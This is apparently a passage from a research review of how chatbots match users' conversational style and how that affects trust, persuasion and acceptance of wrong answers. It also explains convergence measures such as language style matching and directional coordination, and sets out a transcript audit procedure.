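*An End-to-End Conversational Style Matching Agent* (Hoegen, Aneja and colleagues, 2019) describes a voice agent that worked without a human operator. Thirty people talked to it for 15 to 20 minutes, half with matching switched on and half as a control group. The agent tracked the user's pronouns, repetition and length of speech, as well as pace, pitch and loudness. To match wording, it took the ten most likely replies from its language model, which usually meant nearly the same thing, and ranked those closest to the user's style higher. It also adjusted its voice to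 follow changes in the user's.

The result depended on how people talked. Following the linguist Deborah Tannen, Hoegen and colleagues divided speakers into "high consideration", who pause more and speak with restraint, and "high involvement", who talk faster and louder and often overlap with the other person. The considerate speakers trusted the agent more when it matched them, but matching made no difference to the involved speakers' trust. Hoegen and colleagues had predicted a difference in this direction, so the result is less likely to be due to chance. But only 14 of the 30 people were considerate speakers, nine with the matching agent and five with the other, so one or two unusual people could have changed the outcome.

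Like Kagami, this agent averaged the user's style over the last five turns, so the averaging doesn't explain why the two experiments disagree. But this agent compared its possible replies directly with the features it had measured, whereas Kagami received a few adjectives. This agent also matched sound, which is impossible in text. A quiet speaker may well find a loud, fast voice unpleasant in a way that no choice of pronouns would be.

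Other work suggests that an agent can benefit from resembling its user without adjusting its style. Hoegen and colleagues describe a study by Shamekhi and colleagues that found no single best conversational style for an agent, because people liked whichever agent shared their own. That would help explain Brandt and Wang's result, since a fixed style can resemble the user's without any distracting shifts. It also adds to the worry that a fixed style favours people who already write that way.

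Results for matching in text are more mixed. One study found that users felt less frustrated and found the task less work when a chatbot aligned its language with theirs. Another found no significant effect on satisfaction or trustworthiness when a negotiating chatbot reused its partner's words. Both appear in the background chapter of a student thesis that went on to measure whether people changed their minds, which is a more demanding test than a trust rating.

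### Arguing with a chatbot that sounds like you

In *Why Are You Arguing With Me?*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, McMahon (2026) had 20 people, mostly students and acquaintances, debate statements such as "21 should be the legal driving age worldwide". Each person had six debates of up to five minutes, three with an agent that matched their style and three with one that avoided it. Both agents ran on the same OpenAI model and argued against the participant's view. Participants rated their agreement with each statement from 0 to 100 before and after the debate, and rated the agents from 1 to 5 at the end.

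| Measure | Matching agent | Contrasting agent | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift toward the agent's view, in points | 5.7 | 7.2 | 0.970 |
| Trust in the agent | 3.08 | 2.79 | 0.218 |
| Felt persuaded | 2.84 | 2.53 | 0.465 |
| Agent communicated like the participant | 2.95 | 2.42 | 0.250 |
| Understood the agent's arguments | 4.00 | 3.16 | 0.028 |
| Conversations were mentally demanding | 2.11 | 2.74 | 0.032 |

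In McMahon's thesis, participants reported more trust in the agent that matched them but moved slightly further toward the view of the one that didn't. Neither difference was close to significant, and with 20 people only a large effect would have been. The thesis is still useful because it measured trust and persuasion separately. Participants who trusted the matching agent more moved less toward its view. That correlation was significant, although McMahon only looked for it after seeing the main results. A trust questionnaire may be a poor guide to how much a chatbot influences people.

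McMahon also found that the contrasting agent divided people. Some moved a long way toward its position, while five of the 20 ended up, on average, further from it than they had started. The matching agent had this effect on only one person. If the pattern holds up, it would mean that matching makes a chatbot's influence more consistent across people without making it stronger. But a difference of five people to one could easily be chance.

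The two agents differed in more than how closely they matched the participant's writing. To make the contrasting agent sound natural, McMahon let it choose between two characters, an analyst who stuck to evidence and a policy adviser who wrote formally about consequences for society. Both characters sound like experts, and people may defer to expertise. The matching agent had to mirror the participant's sentences and hit numerical targets for similarity, which left it less room to argue well. It reused about twice as many of the participant's words as the other agent did, but the two scored similarly on matching function words, with LSM scores of 0.58 and 0.52.

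Matching might help people check what they are told by making it easier to follow. The last two rows of the table show that participants understood the matching agent better and found it less tiring, and each difference was significant when considered on its own. But the contrasting agent tended toward formal, complicated prose, which is harder for anyone to read, so an agent that wrote plainly to everyone might have done just as well.

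### When people echo the machine

Users also match chatbots, but this may not mean that they trust the assistant. In *Less Trust, More Mirroring Words* (2025), 42 people played a resource-allocation game in a team with an AI and another person. The other person worked for the researchers and had been trained to express high, neutral or low trust. Participants echoed more words when there was less trust, which the paper interprets as a response to uncertainty.

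People have more reason to settle on shared words with a partner they aren't sure about, and in the investment games too, some kinds of repetition were associated with more cheating. Rising similarity in a transcript therefore can't substitute for measuring trust. The finding does not show how people respond when the machine echoes them.

### Warmth and the decision to check

The experiments that measured whether users check a chatbot's answers studied warmth, which a chatbot shows to every user however they write, rather than matching.

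People may feel that a chatbot is like them simply because it is friendly. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people, most of them young adults, talk to versions of Google's Gemini 2.0. For about half of the participants, the chatbot's instructions set its warmth and competence separately to low, medium or high. Participants rated the warmest versions as more similar to themselves than the coldest, by about one point on a seven-point scale, although no version was instructed to copy anyone.

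Warmth also raised reported trust, but only by 0.6 points between the lowest and highest settings, and nearly all of that increase came between low and medium. Competence raised it by 2.3 points. The comparison slightly overstates the effect of competence, since a chatbot told to be barely competent is worse than anything a company would sell. Even so, it suggests that people don't trust a chatbot mainly for its manner.

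For the other participants, the chatbots varied in two kinds of empathy. Participants trusted a chatbot about half a point more when it seemed to understand what the user was feeling. They trusted it no more when it seemed to share the feeling, though they found it more humanlike. If this holds for matching, an assistant that stopped echoing its users' panic or delight would lose little trust, as long as it still showed that it had understood them.

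In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested directly whether people check a chatbot's answers. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions that are easy to get wrong, such as which non-primate was the first to recognise itself in a mirror. (The answer is the bottlenose dolphin, although many sources name the Asian elephant.) Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was right for three questions and wrong for the other three. Participants could question the chatbot further, search the web, or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

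Half of the participants used a neutral chatbot and half used a warm one. Yazan and colleagues created the warm answers by having the chatbot rewrite the neutral ones, keeping the facts the same. They then gave each warm answer an enthusiastic opening, some emoji and a friendly offer to explore the topic further. Because both chatbots were wrong equally often, any difference in what people believed had to come from the style. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the training that made the models warm also made them less accurate.

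Warmth had no significant effect on whether people asked the chatbot more questions, consulted another AI or opened ordinary websites. These choices seemed to depend on the person, since 82 participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots in general were much less likely to look elsewhere.

Warmth made people more likely to choose the chatbot's answer when it was wrong (p = 0.030). Yazan and colleagues estimate that it roughly doubled the odds, so someone who would have accepted a given wrong answer from the neutral chatbot half the time would have accepted it from the warm one about two times in three. They think that people who found conflicting sources were unsure whom to believe, and that a friendly tone led them to side with the chatbot. Only seven participants mentioned its warmth when explaining how they had decided whether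 to trust it, and four of those saw it as a reason for distrust.

This is the best available evidence that style can make people less critical, but it isn't strong. The estimated effect of warmth on agreement was almost the same when the chatbot was correct, though it narrowly missed significance there (p = 0.057). Warmth may therefore make people agree slightly more with whatever the chatbot tells them. Whether that harms them depends on how often the chatbot is wrong, which in this experiment was half the time by design. Warmth also didn't significantly reduce the number of questions people got right when the chatbot was wrong. Each question had four options, so a participant who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one. The sample may also be unusual, because most people who started the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension.

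The experiment also shows that counting visits to websites is a poor way to measure scrutiny. People who opened a larger number of ordinary web pages were no more accurate. Yazan and colleagues suggest that they were often looking for a single source that supported the chatbot's answer, which they had seen first. A matching assistant could make users' checks less critical without changing how many they make, and a count of visits would not detect this.

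### Taking advice

Many questions that people bring to assistants have no answer key. Oleksa (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot*, another Leiden bachelor's thesis, tested whether tone affects how far people follow advice on moral dilemmas, for instance whether a junior accountant should report the boss who had helped her get hired. Each of 108 participants gave an answer on a scale from 0 to 100, read advice from a chatbot that recommended a point roughly 15 to 20 away, could discuss it, and then answered again. Oleksa measured the influence of the advice with a standard formula:

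weight of advice = (first answer − final answer) ÷ (first answer − advice)

A person who starts at 40, hears a recommendation of 60 and ends at 50 has moved halfway to the recommendation, for a score of 0.5. A score of 0 means the advice changed nothing, and a negative score means the person moved away from it.

The chatbot was impersonal with one group, warm with another, and with a third it wrote as if it and the user were facing the problem together, using "we" and "our". The average weight of advice was 0.19 for the impersonal version, 0.26 for the warm one and 0.14 for the one that used "we". These differences could easily be chance (p = 0.254).

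This is weak evidence that tone doesn't matter, because participants did not notice the tone. They rated the warm chatbot no warmer than the impersonal one. The chatbot meant to say "we" did so nearly twice per hundred words, while the impersonal one almost never did, but this did not make people feel more strongly that they and the chatbot were in the same situation. Oleksa suggests that users now expect some friendliness from every chatbot, so even an impersonal one may seem fairly warm. Yazan and colleagues had a similar problem, because their participants rated the neutral chatbot 4.78 out of 7 for warmth.

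The warm chatbot had more influence than the impersonal one among participants who were less confident in their first answer (0.28 against 0.11), but the difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the roughly sixteen comparisons Oleksa made after the main analysis. A reliable difference would be worrying, because people who are unsure of their own judgment are probably also the least able to judge the advice.

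The warm chatbot kept people talking longer, typically for three turns, compared with one for each of the others. But longer conversations did not make people follow the advice more, so usage figures would have been a poor measure of the chatbot's influence.

In an early trial of the same experiment, the chatbot never changed its recommendation, however the discussion went, and participants moved away from its advice in about a quarter of cases. One wrote, "If you're being stubborn, then I'll be stubborn too." The chatbot's friendly manner did not make up for its inflexibility, and matching the user's style presumably wouldn't either.

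When a chatbot's advice is right, users lose out by ignoring it. In *Mind the Style* (2026), Derner, Kučera and colleagues had 312 people look for an embassy on a city map with directions from either a friendly chatbot or a terse one. Those who used the friendly chatbot were more satisfied, by about a third of a standard deviation, and 76 percent of them found the embassy, compared with 62 percent of those who used the terse one. The friendly chatbot also repeated its instructions when people seemed confused and sometimes mentioned landmarks, so tone may not explain the whole difference. Another 158 people, who read written directions instead of using a chatbot, did best.

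Derner and colleagues found that style affected users even though neither side matched the other much. The participants' own writing shifted toward the chatbot's in only a few features.

### What these experiments measured

The experiments cover some outcomes far better than others. The table shows which experiments varied how closely the machine matched its user, which varied the machine's warmth, and which outcomes each measured.

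| Outcome | Experiments that varied matching | Experiments that varied warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Liking or satisfaction | Brandt and Wang; Metcalf and colleagues; McMahon | Derner and colleagues |
| Reported trust | Brandt and Wang; Metcalf and colleagues; Hoegen and colleagues; McMahon | Kadambi and colleagues |
| Change of opinion where no answer is correct | McMahon | Oleksa |
| Looking at other sources | None | Yazan and colleagues |
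| Accepting wrong answers | None | Yazan and colleagues |

Sun and Wang's experiment varied a chatbot's praise and agreement and had people discuss a matter of opinion, so it does not fill either gap.

The argument about unearned trust depends on users accepting more mistakes from an assistant that matches their writing, and none of these experiments tested whether they do. The disappointing trust ratings are only weak evidence against the argument. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people accepted more wrong answers from the warm chatbot without checking any less, and most didn't mention its tone, so a trust questionnaire might have missed the effect.

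## How convergence is measured in transcripts

The adaptive chatbot in Brandt and Wang's experiment had about the same average language style matching (LSM) score as the static one, although participants rated the two differently. Another measure might have shown a difference. Researchers have to decide whether to measure how similar an assistant's writing is to the user's or how much it changes in response to the user's, since either can occur without the other.

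Two styles can also start far apart and grow closer over a conversation. *Coordinating Chaos* (Litterer, Jurgens and Card, 2025) reviewed 25 measures for conversations between people. Most measure how similar two speakers are, fewer measure whether one follows the other, and only three can show whether the gap narrows. Researchers have used the name "language style matching" for both similarity and following.

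### Language style matching

To calculate an LSM score, a researcher works out what percentage of each person's words belong to a category such as pronouns. If the two percentages are a and b, the score for that category is:

LSM = 1 − |a − b| ÷ (a + b)

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, not which person used the category more. The score is 1 when both people use the category equally often and 0 when only one of them uses it. The researcher averages the scores over all the categories, usually eight or nine kinds of function words. Durandard and colleagues add 0.0001 to the bottom of the fraction to avoid dividing by zero, so two people who never use a category score 1 for it.

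Suppose a user's pronoun rate alternates between 4 and 12 percent. Assistant A's rate is 1 percent when the user's is 4 and 3 percent when the user's is 12, while Assistant B's is always 8 percent.

| User's rate | A's rate | A's LSM | B's rate | B's LSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1% | 0.40 | 8% | 0.67 |
| 12% | 3% | 0.40 | 8% | 0.80 |
| Average | | 0.40 | | 0.73 |

Assistant A triples its pronoun use whenever the user does, but it scores low because it uses few pronouns overall. Assistant B scores much higher even though it doesn't adjust to the user's changes. The gap grows if the researcher totals each side's words over the whole conversation before calculating the score, as Durandard and colleagues mostly did. With messages of equal length, the user and Assistant B would then both have a pronoun rate of 8 percent, so B would score a perfect 1, while A would stay at 0.40.

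A developer who capped language style matching (LSM) would therefore restrict an assistant whose style stays constant, but not one that follows every change in the user's style. The score also depends on who the user is. An assistant that writes like a lawyer will score high with lawyers without adapting to them. Doyle, Yurovsky and Frank (2016), in *A robust framework for estimating linguistic alignment in Twitter conversations*, raise the same problem about a speed-dating study in which people with similar styles were more likely to form a connection. Those people may have written or spoken alike because they had similar backgrounds.

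### Directional coordination

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee (2011), in *Chameleons in imagined conversations*, measured following instead. They asked how much more likely a reply is to contain a feature when the message before it contained that feature:

directional coordination = P(reply has it | message has it) − P(reply has it)

P stands for probability, and the vertical line means "given that". Suppose a user and an assistant have 100 exchanges, and a researcher counts the messages that contain a negation such as "not" or "never".

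| | Reply has a negation | Reply has none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message has a negation | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| User's message has none | 22 | 38 | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Of the 40 replies that follow a user message with a negation, 28 (0.70) contain one too. Of all 100 replies, 50 (0.50) contain one. Directional coordination is the difference, 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. If the assistant had ignored the user's negations, about 20 of those 40 replies would have contained one, and the result would have been about zero. A negative result would mean that the assistant uses a feature less often right after the user has used it.

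LSM can't distinguish these cases. It is calculated from the share of messages that contain a negation (0.40 for the user and 0.50 for the assistant), so it is 0.89 whether 28 of the replies follow a negation or only 20. Doyle and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a speaker uses a feature only when the partner's previous message lacks it. If both use the feature in half of their messages, LSM is close to 1, but directional coordination is −0.50.

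Directional coordination also measures each side's matching separately, whereas LSM gives one score for the pair. A researcher can swap the roles to measure how much the user follows the assistant. This method works for any feature that a message either has or lacks, so an auditor could apply it to emoji or missing apostrophes as well as function words.

The weakness of directional coordination is that it ignores how often a feature appears within a message. If Assistant A's replies were 100 words long, they would contain one pronoun or three, so every reply would contain at least one and A's directional coordination would be zero. A researcher would have to compare rates to detect what A is doing, for example by calculating the correlation between the user's pronoun rate and the assistant's across exchanges, which would be 1 for A.

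Researchers also can't infer a motive from a positive score. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee analysed about 220,000 exchanges from film scripts and found that characters matched each other's use of all nine kinds of function words studied. Scriptwriters gain no approval from their characters, so people seem to write this way partly out of habit.

### Correcting for how common a feature is

Doyle and colleagues show that directional coordination depends on how often the first speaker uses the feature. The formula can be rewritten as:

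directional coordination = (1 − P(message has it)) × (P(reply has it | message has it) − P(reply has it | message lacks it))

In the example, this is 0.60 × (0.70 − 0.37), which is again 0.20. Suppose another user writes a negation in 80 percent of messages, and the assistant still uses one in 70 percent of replies to messages that have a negation and 37 percent of replies to those that don't. The first factor falls to 0.20 and the score to 0.07. The assistant would appear to follow the second user much less, although it responds to both users in the same way.

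Doyle and colleagues solve this by comparing odds. After a message with a negation, the odds that the reply contains one are 28 to 12, or 2.33. After a message without one, they are 22 to 38, or 0.58. The first figure is about four times the second, and this would be true for both users. The measure is the logarithm of this ratio, so zero means no following and a negative number means the speaker moves away. Here it is about 1.39.

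Researchers estimate convergence with a statistical model that covers all the conversations at once. When a user and an assistant have exchanged only a few messages, the model moves their estimate toward the overall average, which prevents a couple of unusual replies from producing an extreme score. This could hide the fact that an assistant treats a small group of users differently, but researchers can use the model to estimate a separate average for each group.

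Doyle and colleagues tested the measures on simulated conversations between 500 pairs, who exchanged about five messages and replies each. Their own measure rose steadily with the true amount of following, however common the word was. LSM was highest when the simulated speakers ignored each other, because they all used the word at the same underlying rate and reacting to a partner could only make their rates differ. The test somewhat favoured the new measure, because the simulation added following on the same logarithmic scale as the measure. Litterer and colleagues recommend the new measure, along with a simpler regression that controls for length, but want more testing of both.

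### Sentence structure and overall style

In *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, Kandra and colleagues measured whether one speaker copies the way the other builds sentences, which counting function words can't show. They used software to break sentences down into grammar rules, such as one that builds a phrase from an article and a noun. They took rules that one speaker used in the last 49 percent of a conversation and checked whether the other speaker had used them in the first 49 percent, leaving out the middle 2 percent to avoid counting immediate repetition. For comparison, they ran the same check against the first part of an unrelated conversation.

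The analysis allowed for how common each rule is, since common rules also appear in unrelated conversations, and for how many different rules the earlier speaker had used. It also excluded repetitions that used identical words. In 650 telephone conversations between people, the odds of finding an average rule in the partner's earlier speech were about a quarter higher in the same conversation than in an unrelated one. Like directional coordination, the method is limited because it records only whether a speaker used a rule, not how often.

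In *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how complicated people's sentences were instead of which rules they repeated. They divided each conversation into eight parts and checked whether the difference between the speakers shrank. In German conversations in which one person explained a board game, the explainers' sentences became simpler and closer to the listeners', which looks more like an effort to be understood than copying. In chats between people and language models, no single measure of complexity showed significant narrowing, but the researchers found a pattern when they considered four measures together.

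Style embeddings cover more of a person's style in a single comparison. A trained model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and sentences in a similar style get similar lists even when they are about different things. Derner and colleagues used embeddings to compare participants' messages with the chatbot's, and compared length and emotional tone separately. Embeddings may pick up slang and punctuation that a count of function words would miss. But they measure similarity, so Assistant B's problem remains. A high score also doesn't show which layer of the writing matched, so a developer who wanted to limit only emoji would still have to count them.

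### Random partners, shuffled turns and replaced replies

A similarity score means little until a researcher knows what it would have been without any adaptation. One way to find out is to compare people's similarity to their own partner with their similarity to someone else's. Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026), in *Who Accommodates Whom?*, did this with 1,319 English conversations between people and GPT-4o. For each user message, they calculated how similar its function words were to the assistant's previous message, and then to a random assistant message from another conversation. They did the same for the assistant's replies and fitted this equation to each side:

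similarity = β0 + β1 × own partner + β2 × turn + β3 × own partner × turn

"Own partner" is 1 for the real partner and 0 for the random one, and "turn" is the turn's position in the conversation. β1 is how much more similar the speaker is to the real partner than to the random one on average, and β3 is how much that difference grows with each turn. If β2 is close to zero, similarity to random partners is not changing over time.

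Researchers have to run this within-versus-between design in both directions. If a user's message resembles the assistant's previous one, the user may have adapted to the assistant, or the assistant may already have adapted to the user. Chen and colleagues conclude that much of the similarity on the user's side comes from the assistant adapting to the user.

The choice of random partners also matters. The growth in users' similarity had a p-value of 0.056 in one version of the analysis and 0.003 in a second version that drew different partners. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the second version with ten different draws, and the growth was significant every time. The turn at which the analysis starts can matter just as much. The assistant's similarity to the user fell significantly over turns when they included its first reply, but was flat when they left it out.

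Shuffling changes only the order of a conversation. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee shuffled each film character's lines within a conversation and found that coordination dropped, so the original result couldn't have come only from the characters or the topic. Coordination also fell when they compared lines with a later reply instead of the next one, which keeps the topic closer than shuffling does. Wang and colleagues repeated the shuffling at least 1,000 times to see what range of results chance would produce.

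However, shuffling would miss an assistant that adopts a user's style in its first reply and then keeps it, because its replies would fit the user equally well in any order. Comparison with random partners would detect this, so an auditor needs both tests.

Neither design shows how a person would have answered the same message. Blevins and colleagues solved this by replacing turns in existing conversations between people. They gave a model at least the first five turns, had it write the next one, and compared its reply with what the person had written and with a random line from another conversation. Because the model and the person were answering the same message, the message and its topic are unlikely to explain a difference between their replies.

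Nobody in these conversations was talking to the model. The other speaker's later lines respond to the original person, so they may make little sense after the model's replies. The conversations came from film scripts, radio interviews and dialogues written for English learners, none of which is much like asking an assistant for help. Turns in the radio interviews averaged about 48 words, but Blevins and colleagues cut the models' replies off at 40 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the models couldn't match the longer turns.

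### Other explanations for a high score

Message length can make an assistant seem to follow a user's wording when it doesn't. If 2 percent of an assistant's words are negations, a 20-word reply has about a 33 percent chance of containing one, and a 100-word reply has an 87 percent chance. Users' long messages are also more likely to contain negations, so an assistant that gives long answers to long messages will seem to follow users' negations even if it matches only length. *Not that much power* (2018) reports that an apparent effect of social power on matching disappeared or reversed once the analysis controlled for features such as length. Measuring how often a word type occurs, rather than whether it occurs, reduces the effect of length but doesn't remove it. Litterer and colleagues cite evidence that the LSM of single messages can vary by up to 0.15 because of length alone.

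Very short messages cause a different problem. A user who writes "What?" has used no articles, conjunctions or negations. For each of those categories, LSM will be 0 if the reply contains a word from it and 1 if it doesn't. Blevins and colleagues found that this can make a model look more accommodating than it is. In one conversation, a customer said "I will take ten." The person replying asked whether the customer wanted "some baby's breath" (a flower), while the model asked, "Do you want them delivered?" The model scored higher for matching quantifiers because it hadn't used "some". The largest model in one family used fewer quantifiers than people did, whether or not the previous line contained one.

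Durandard and colleagues dealt with this by leaving out conversations with messages of fewer than 20 words. That would exclude many ordinary users. The median user message in Chen and colleagues' sample had 18 words, and the message about quitting after the boss's outburst had 19. The average was 324 because some users pasted in long texts, so an auditor who relied on it would think short messages were rare.

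A shared topic affects nouns most, since both sides have to name what they are discussing. Blevins reduced this problem by counting only the 100 most frequent nouns that had at least one synonym, so that a speaker could have chosen another word. She couldn't apply that filter to Russian or Turkish. Even when a synonym is available, repeating the user's noun may be the clearest way to answer.

Combining conversations can greatly increase the distortion caused by topic. Suppose half of an assistant's conversations are about cars. In these, "car" appears in 80 percent of the user's messages and 80 percent of the replies, but a reply is no more likely to contain the word when the message does. The word never appears in the other half. Directional coordination is zero within each conversation. Across all conversations, however, 80 percent of replies to messages with "car" contain the word, compared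 with 40 percent of replies overall, which gives a score of 0.40.

Calculating the score separately for each conversation avoids this, but many conversations are too short. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee dropped pairs of characters if any count they needed was below ten. Blevins studied chats of two to ten exchanges, so the same rule would have removed nearly all of them.

Genre influences function words as well. Instructions contain few first-person pronouns and stories contain many, whoever writes them. Chen and colleagues didn't match their random partners by topic. Users' extra similarity to their own assistant was about three times as large in conversations about coding as in conversations that fit none of the study's topic categories. Much of the extra similarity in coding conversations probably came from both parties writing about code rather than from one adapting to the other. Kandra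 and colleagues avoided existing collections of user chats because each user gives different instructions. Instead, they had models talk to each other about a single question.

Some users ask for a style, for example by writing "answer in lowercase", and that request can affect every later reply. Users may also have chosen a tone in their settings, which a transcript usually won't show. An auditor who counts these cases as spontaneous matching will overstate the problem.

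Whether an assistant over-converges also depends on the people a researcher compares it with. Blevins measured directional coordination for function words and found average scores of 0.036 in the dialogues for English learners and about 0.02 for both sides of technical support chats. An assistant that scored 0.03 would therefore over-converge compared with the technical support chats but not compared with the learners' dialogues.

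Telephone calls are an even stranger standard. Chen and colleagues found that callers' function words were more similar to a random speaker's than to their partner's. They suggest this is because one person tends to tell a story while the other listens. By that standard, almost any assistant would seem to match too much. Speech also differs from writing, and the phone turns averaged only 18 words. People who give written help with similar problems would be a fairer comparison.

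Published ranges for language style matching (LSM) scores are not much help. Durandard and colleagues quote the makers of the word-counting software LIWC, who give 0.83 to 0.94 for most conversations and 0.75 to 0.88 for other texts. But in Muir and colleagues' experiment, negotiators who were not told to mimic averaged 0.73 in conversation, below even the range for other texts. Scores are comparable only if researchers used the same categories and scored texts of similar length in the same way.

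### A procedure for an audit

An auditor with access to an assistant's transcripts could proceed as follows.

1. **Choose the layers and the standard before looking at the results.** For example, the assistant should follow users' emoji and negations no more than human helpers do. An auditor who tries many measures first can usually find one that gives the desired answer.

2. **Collect comparable conversations.** The human ones should be in writing, with one person helping another on similar tasks. For the assistant, the auditor should record the model version, the developer's instructions and any tone the user has selected.

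3. **Clean the text.** Remove pasted documents, code and quotations. Put translations, edits and conversations in which the user asks for a style into a separate group. Check that the word lists recognise spellings such as "u" and "aint", or the counts will be wrong for the users who write that way.

4. **Measure following.** Where there are enough exchanges, calculate directional coordination for each feature within each conversation. For shorter conversations, use a model like Doyle and colleagues' and add the length of the message and reply as controls. Compare rates as well if nearly every reply contains the feature.

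5. **Measure similarity separately.** Calculate LSM over whole conversations and, if possible, the similarity of style embeddings. A high result here with no sign of following may mean that the assistant has a steady voice that happens to resemble the user's.

6. **Find out what chance would produce.** Shuffle the replies within each conversation at least 1,000 times and recalculate the score for following. For similarity, pair each user with replies from other conversations on the same topic and of similar length. Repeat this with several random draws, and include the assistant's first reply, since much of the matching may happen there.

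7. **Have the assistant answer for the human helpers.** Give it each human conversation up to the point where the helper replied, ask for a reply of about the same length, and compare both replies with the message they answer. This holds the topic and the user constant.

8. **Break the results down.** Report each layer, task and group of users separately, because an average can hide an assistant that copies dialect but not punctuation. To calculate margins of error, resample whole conversations rather than single messages, since messages from one conversation are not independent.

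9. **Read some of the conversations.** Look at the highest and lowest scores for requests, quotations or topics that the cleaning missed. Report over-convergence in a layer only if the assistant exceeds the human helpers both in its real conversations and in the replaced replies. If the two disagree, publish both results.

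## Whether assistants over-converge and whether training causes it

Two studies of the same ChatGPT conversations seem to contradict each other. Blevins found that ChatGPT matched its users much more than people match each other, while Durandard and colleagues found that it matched them less. Both studies used WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations that people let researchers record in return for free use of a chatbot.

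### Opposite results from the same conversations

Blevins measured directional coordination in up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages. The table gives the English results and, for comparison, results from two kinds of conversation between people.

| Feature | ChatGPT | Its users | Dialogues for English learners | Technical support chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function words, average | 0.068 | 0.035 | 0.036 | 0.021 |
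| Negations | 0.213 | 0.081 | −0.005 | 0.012 |
| Personal pronouns | 0.086 | 0.048 | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Prepositions | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.019 |
| Quantifiers | 0.067 | 0.033 | 0.084 | 0.040 |
| Common nouns | 0.442 | 0.141 | 0.132 | 0.104 |

ChatGPT scored 0.068, which means it was about 7 percentage points more likely than usual to use a type of function word right after the user had used it. That is about twice its users' score, and for nouns it scored about three times as high as they did. In all eight languages, ChatGPT scored higher than its users for function words, by 95 to 213 percent. The users scored about as high as people do with each other, so Blevins concludes that people adapt to ChatGPT much as they would to another person.

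How far ChatGPT exceeds the human level depends on the feature and on which people it is compared with. It scored higher than the technical support chats on all nine types of function word. It scored higher than the learners' dialogues on five types and lower on articles, conjunctions, prepositions and quantifiers. Negations account for most of the difference between ChatGPT's average and the average for the learners' dialogues. Without negations, the averages would be 0.050 for ChatGPT and 0.041 for the learners' dialogues.

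Durandard and colleagues calculated language style matching (LSM) over whole conversations. ChatGPT averaged 0.68 in the WildChat collection. In a second collection, LMSYS, 25 models averaged from 0.63 for a version of Llama to 0.72 for Claude 2. These averages are all well below the published range for most human conversations, 0.83 to 0.94.

### Why both results can be right

An assistant can score low on one of LSM and directional coordination and high on the other, because LSM measures how similar its style is to the user's, while directional coordination measures how much it follows the user's word choices. An assistant that writes three paragraphs in reply to "fix this" will use articles and pronouns at very different rates from the user. If it also becomes a few percentage points more likely to use a negation when the user has just used one, its coordination score rises but its LSM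 score barely changes.

Another experiment by Durandard and colleagues suggests that much of the low LSM comes from questions and answers being different kinds of text. They had models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families continue 571 excerpts from novels, which meant writing more of the same kind of text, and the average scores rose to between 0.77 and 0.82.

The published range is a poor standard anyway. When Blevins and colleagues calculated LSM for single turns in conversations between people, the averages were only 0.53 to 0.54, mainly because single turns are short. A score of 0.68 therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT matches less than a person would, or rule out over-convergence in a particular layer.

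### How much of the gap is length and topic

One weakness of Blevins's result is that ChatGPT writes far more than its users do. In the WildChat conversations that Chen and colleagues studied, the median reply was 271 words long and the median user message was 18.

Unequal message length can make one side look more responsive. Doyle and colleagues showed that one side's directional coordination score is lower when the other side uses a feature most of the time. Suppose 20 percent of a user's messages and 60 percent of the assistant's longer replies contain a negation, and each side is 20 points more likely to use one after the other has just used one than after it hasn't. The assistant would score 0.16 and the user 0.08, although they react equally strongly. Length alone could therefore produce a twofold difference in function words. Nobody has shown that it does, but the ratio doesn't establish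 that ChatGPT adapts twice as much.

This problem affects nouns even more. A 271-word reply can easily repeat every noun in an 18-word message, but the user's next 18 words can't repeat most of the nouns in the reply. Topic also adds to the effect. Suppose half of all conversations are about programming, and in those conversations "code" appears in 80 percent of replies and 20 percent of user messages, regardless of what the other side has just written. Measured across all conversations, the assistant's score for "code" is 0.40 and the user's is 0.10. That gap is close to the one Blevins found, even though neither side in this example is copying the other.

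The lists of nouns also suggest that topic matters. The English list contains many general words, such as "time", "way" and "day". The Chinese list is full of specific ones, including the words for diabetes, coupon and semiconductor, and Chinese has the highest noun score of the eight languages, at 0.590. An assistant would find it hard to avoid such specific words when answering questions on those topics.

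Blevins and colleagues replaced turns in existing conversations with model replies. Their experiment gives a better idea of how much of the difference remains, because the model and the person answered the same message and the models' replies were short. In film dialogue, about 30 percent of the distinct words in a typical chat model's reply had already appeared in the previous line, compared with 24 percent for the original speakers. The difference was smaller in dialogues for English learners, and in radio interviews the chat models repeated less than people did. The excess in casual conversation therefore looks modest, and far smaller than three to one.

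### The first reply and the rest of the conversation

Chen and colleagues' comparison with random partners avoids most of the problem with length. It pairs one user message with one assistant reply in both directions, so the difference in length affects both results about equally.

In the 1,319 conversations, GPT-4o's writing was 0.068 more similar to its own user's than to a random user's, and users' writing was 0.037 more similar to GPT-4o's replies to them than to random replies. (These numbers are almost the same as Blevins's, but the units are different.) This is better evidence that the assistant does more of the adapting. It may still overstate how much more, since a reply has to address the user's message, whereas a user can change the subject or just write "continue". The extra similarity was greatest in articles and prepositions, whose use depends a lot on the kind of text.

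GPT-4o adapted most in its first reply, where the extra similarity was 0.171. The extra similarity then settled at around 0.068 and showed no further trend over the next ten replies. Durandard and colleagues found the same pattern with LSM, which fell between the first and second exchanges and then stayed level.

Some of the first reply's lead may come from how Chen and colleagues chose random partners. They drew them from any point in other conversations, and an opening message is probably fuller than a later one like "shorter please", so it would resemble almost any reply more closely. But neither study shows any sign of the assistant's replies growing steadily closer to the user's writing. An assistant that writes "u" for "you" will probably start in its first reply, so a rule that only compared each reply with the previous one would miss it.

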